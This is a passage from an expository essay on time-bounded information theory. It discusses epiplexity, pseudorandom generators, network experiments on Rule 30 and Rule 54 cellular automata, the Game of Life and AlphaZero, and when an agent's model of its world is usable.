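It also has a consequence that Kosoy and Appel find odd. The bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because a closer look might always reveal the program at a smaller scale. As a result, an agent in this theory can never prefer that the universe run fewer computations. A selfish agent must regard its own death as the worst possible outcome and always welcome extra copies of itself. People don't seem to be like this, since we can imagine worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel list several possible explanations, including a flaw in the theory.

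The theory takes beliefs about computations as an input, which is the more immediate limitation for someone who holds Rule 30. It allows them to be certain of the rule and unsure about row 10⁹, but it doesn't explain how a person with limited time should arrive at a credence of one half.

### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues change the measure of information itself. In their theory, an observer describes data by means of a probabilistic model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible outcome and must finish within a time limit T. The full description has two parts, the program and whatever else is needed to pick out the actual data. An outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to pick out, so the average length of the description is

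length of the program + average of log₂(1/p)

The observer uses the program that minimizes this total. The program's length is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with this much time can find. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

A string of n fair coin tosses has a time-bounded entropy of about n bits and very little epiplexity, because a short program can give every string the same probability. If the data are equally likely to be 010101... or 101010..., both quantities are small.

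Pseudorandom generators show how far this differs from the older theories. Suppose a generator stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits. Shannon's measure gives the output at most k bits of information, since the seed determines it. Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time, running the generator increases the time-bounded entropy by more than

n − k − nε − c

where c is a constant and ε is the largest advantage that any polynomial-time test has in telling the output from coin tosses. With a seed of 1,000 bits, an output of a million bits and a negligible ε, the increase is about 999,000 bits. The epiplexity stays close to a constant, so the observer gains almost nothing that they could learn.

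The reason is that any feasible model that noticeably compressed the generator's outputs could also serve as a test for distinguishing them from strings of coin tosses, because it would usually assign the outputs a higher probability. By definition, no feasible test can distinguish the two.

The theorem depends on the unproved assumption that such generators exist, and its observer does not know the seed. Someone who knew the seed could run the generator quickly, and its output would not look random to them. The holder of Rule 30 knows the starting row but lacks the time to compute row 10⁹. The theorem therefore shows that computation can create information for a limited observer, but it does not show that row 10⁹ contains such information for the holder.

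### Three automata

Finzi and colleagues also tested how much language models could learn from cellular automata. They ran each rule on a row of 64 cells and trained networks of one to nine layers to predict from one row what the row would be 48 steps later. The networks were given only examples, so they had to learn the rule from those. The data set contained 100 million tokens (the units a language model predicts), or about 1.6 million rows at one token per cell.

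| Rule | Formula for the new cell | What the networks learned | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | NOT left | Nearly perfect prediction, quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | left XOR (centre OR right) | Nothing | As high as possible | Almost none |
| 54 | centre XOR (left OR right) | Better prediction, gradually, as computing increased | Medium | High |

Rule 15 is easy because each step moves the row one cell to the right and swaps black and white. After 48 steps the swaps cancel out, so if the ends of the row are joined, the answer is the original row moved 48 places. The formulas for Rule 30 and Rule 54 differ only in that "left" and "centre" change places, yet the networks made steady progress on one and none on the other. An automaton's formula is therefore a poor guide to what an observer can learn from its output.

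Finzi and colleagues describe the output of Rule 30 here as intractable to predict with limited computation. But any computer can run 48 steps on 64 cells in a tiny fraction of a second, since that takes only 3,072 updates. In other experiments, their networks learned to predict Rule 30 as well as possible over four steps and over eight. The failure at 48 steps seems to reflect limits on what such a network can compute when it must produce the final row directly, and on what training can find.

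This matters for the estimates because the definition of epiplexity allows any program that finishes in time, whereas Finzi and colleagues searched only among neural networks. Simulating all 1.6 million rows exactly would take about 5 billion updates, or 10 billion simple logical operations. By their formula, a network takes two operations per parameter for each token, so even their smallest network, with roughly 3,000 parameters, needs at least 600 billion operations to run on the same data. A short program that simulated Rule 30 would therefore finish well within the time limit and predict every cell. Under the definition, the time-bounded entropy and the epiplexity would both be close to zero for Rule 30, and also for Rule 54.

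Finzi and colleagues list the restriction to a fixed type of network as a source of error, though they expect such errors to be minor in most cases. For Rule 30, the error would reverse the result. The experiment still provides evidence about what networks learn from examples. It also supports the view that holding a program is useful when the run is short, since anyone with the formula for Rule 30 could have answered every question the networks failed to answer.

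The length of a trained network's program is also hard to measure. Storing every parameter would greatly overstate it, so Finzi and colleagues estimate it in two ways:

- **From the learning curve.** They add up how much worse the network did on each example during training than it would have done at the end. This is easy, but it is only a heuristic. It subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result need not be a bound on anything, and no one has shown that a program of this length would run within the time limit.
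- **From a teacher and a student.** They train a second network on examples that the first one generates, and count the bits needed to send those examples to someone who already has a copy of the second network at each stage. This gives a real program with a known running time, but it usually takes two to ten times as long.

The learning-curve estimates are typically several times larger than the other method's, although the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order. The theory gives little guidance about how large epiplexity can be. Finzi and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), then for some data epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a trillion bits of data, that logarithm is only about 40.

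### Objects that the rules do not mention

Finzi and colleagues argue that an observer with limited time may need a model longer than the program that generated the data. Their main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, an automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce stable blocks, patterns that blink, "gliders" that travel across the grid, and "guns" that fire gliders forever.

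None of these objects appears in the rules, but knowing about them makes prediction take much less computation. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so a glider alone on an empty grid will have moved a million cells diagonally after four million steps. Someone who knows about gliders can work this out with one division, while someone who knows only the rules has to update the cells around the glider four million times.

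On a crowded grid, the observer also needs to recognise many kinds of object and know what happens when they collide. This takes a much longer description than the rules do, and the number of patterns worth knowing grows with the size of the grid. Finzi and colleagues use this idea to define a kind of emergence. Two observers, one with more time than the other, find about the same amount of structure in a single step of the process. Over many steps, the observer with less time needs more structure than the other, and the gap widens as the system gets larger. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, and they expect a proof to be difficult.

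Chess has a similar gap between the rules and a useful model. The rules fit in a few hundred bytes, and the exhaustive search that would play perfectly, given enough time, is also a short program. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, used networks with tens of millions of parameters. Because it learned without human games, its networks contain hardly any information, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, beyond the rules and a short training program.

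Finzi and colleagues looked for the same effect in Rule 54 by training networks to predict the row 64 steps ahead. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others first wrote out the row after every four steps. With little computing power, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their estimated epiplexity at first rose as computing power increased. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step networks gave the shorter description, and both the total description and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the step-by-step networks had probably learned to run the rule, which takes very little information, while the direct networks had to learn about moving patterns and their collisions. Writing out only two, four or eight rows gave no advantage, perhaps because each prediction still covered too many steps.

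Missing information about the starting state can also make the best model longer. In another test, Finzi and colleagues hid up to five cells of a 32-cell row and had networks predict the row after four steps of Rule 30. The networks eventually did as well as possible, but each extra hidden cell multiplied the computing they needed. This fits a method that tries every combination of hidden cells (32 combinations when five are hidden) and drops those that conflict with the cells revealed so far. The generating program contains no such method, because it starts with the whole row.

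In some worlds, a limited observer can learn statistics instead of objects. The Lorenz equations, a simplified model of moving air, are chaotic, so small errors grow rapidly. An error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in one Lyapunov time, so an error of one part in 1,024 takes about seven Lyapunov times to grow as large as the system itself. Finzi and colleagues trained a network to predict the state after 30 Lyapunov times. Knowing the starting state to ten bits of precision made almost no difference. But the network did learn how often the system visits each region. The visited regions form a well-known butterfly shape that is not obvious from the equations. For distant cells of Rule 30, the closest equivalent is that about half of them are black.

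### Having a model and having a usable one

We can say that an agent has a model of its world if what it holds determines the answers to questions about that world. The model is usable for a question if the agent can use the available observations and time to get an answer, or at least a better estimate than it would have without the model. An agent can therefore have a model that is usable for some questions but not for others.

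The table applies this to Ben, who has the rule and starting row of Rule 30 and can make 10¹² updates per question. It is based on the assumption that the distant colours are pseudorandom and evenly split. The rule and starting row determine the answer in every case.

| Question | What Ben can say |
| --- | --- |
| What colour is the centre cell of row 1,000? | The exact colour, after about a million updates |
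| He sees 2,001 neighbouring cells in row 10⁶⁰. What colour is the cell 1,000 rows below the middle one? | The exact colour, after a million updates |
| What fraction of the centre cells in the billion rows after row 10⁶⁰ are black? | Very nearly one half |
| What colour is the centre cell of row 10⁹? | Black or white, with equal credence |

The strongest reply for people who deny that Ben has a model of row 10⁹ is that he would still benefit from buying information he supposedly already has. If he can win $10 by naming the colour of the centre cell, he should pay up to $5 for a printout of the row, because a guess would win only half the time. Algorithmic information theory implies that the printout gives him nothing new, yet if his credence in each colour is one half, it removes exactly one bit of his uncertainty about the cell.

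People on the other side can answer that the generating program is still the best thing to hold, because Ben can build the usable models from it. He could run the Game of Life on small grids, notice the gliders and record their collisions without observing anything outside his computer. AlphaZero's training worked in much this way. A catalogue of objects may also fail when a new kind of object appears, and the rules can then settle what happens. A faster computer would get more answers from the rules, but it would not add collisions missing from the catalogue.

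This is a good reason to value the program, but building a usable model from it may take more computation than the agent has. Finzi and colleagues similarly argue that, for anyone with limited computing power, a description of AlphaZero's training method is different from the result of running it for thousands of hours on specialised chips. For some programs, the effort may produce no usable model. If no feasible method can predict the distant centre cells of Rule 30, no catalogue of objects would help Ben with row 10⁹, and he can improve on a probability of one half only by completing the run or finding someone who has.
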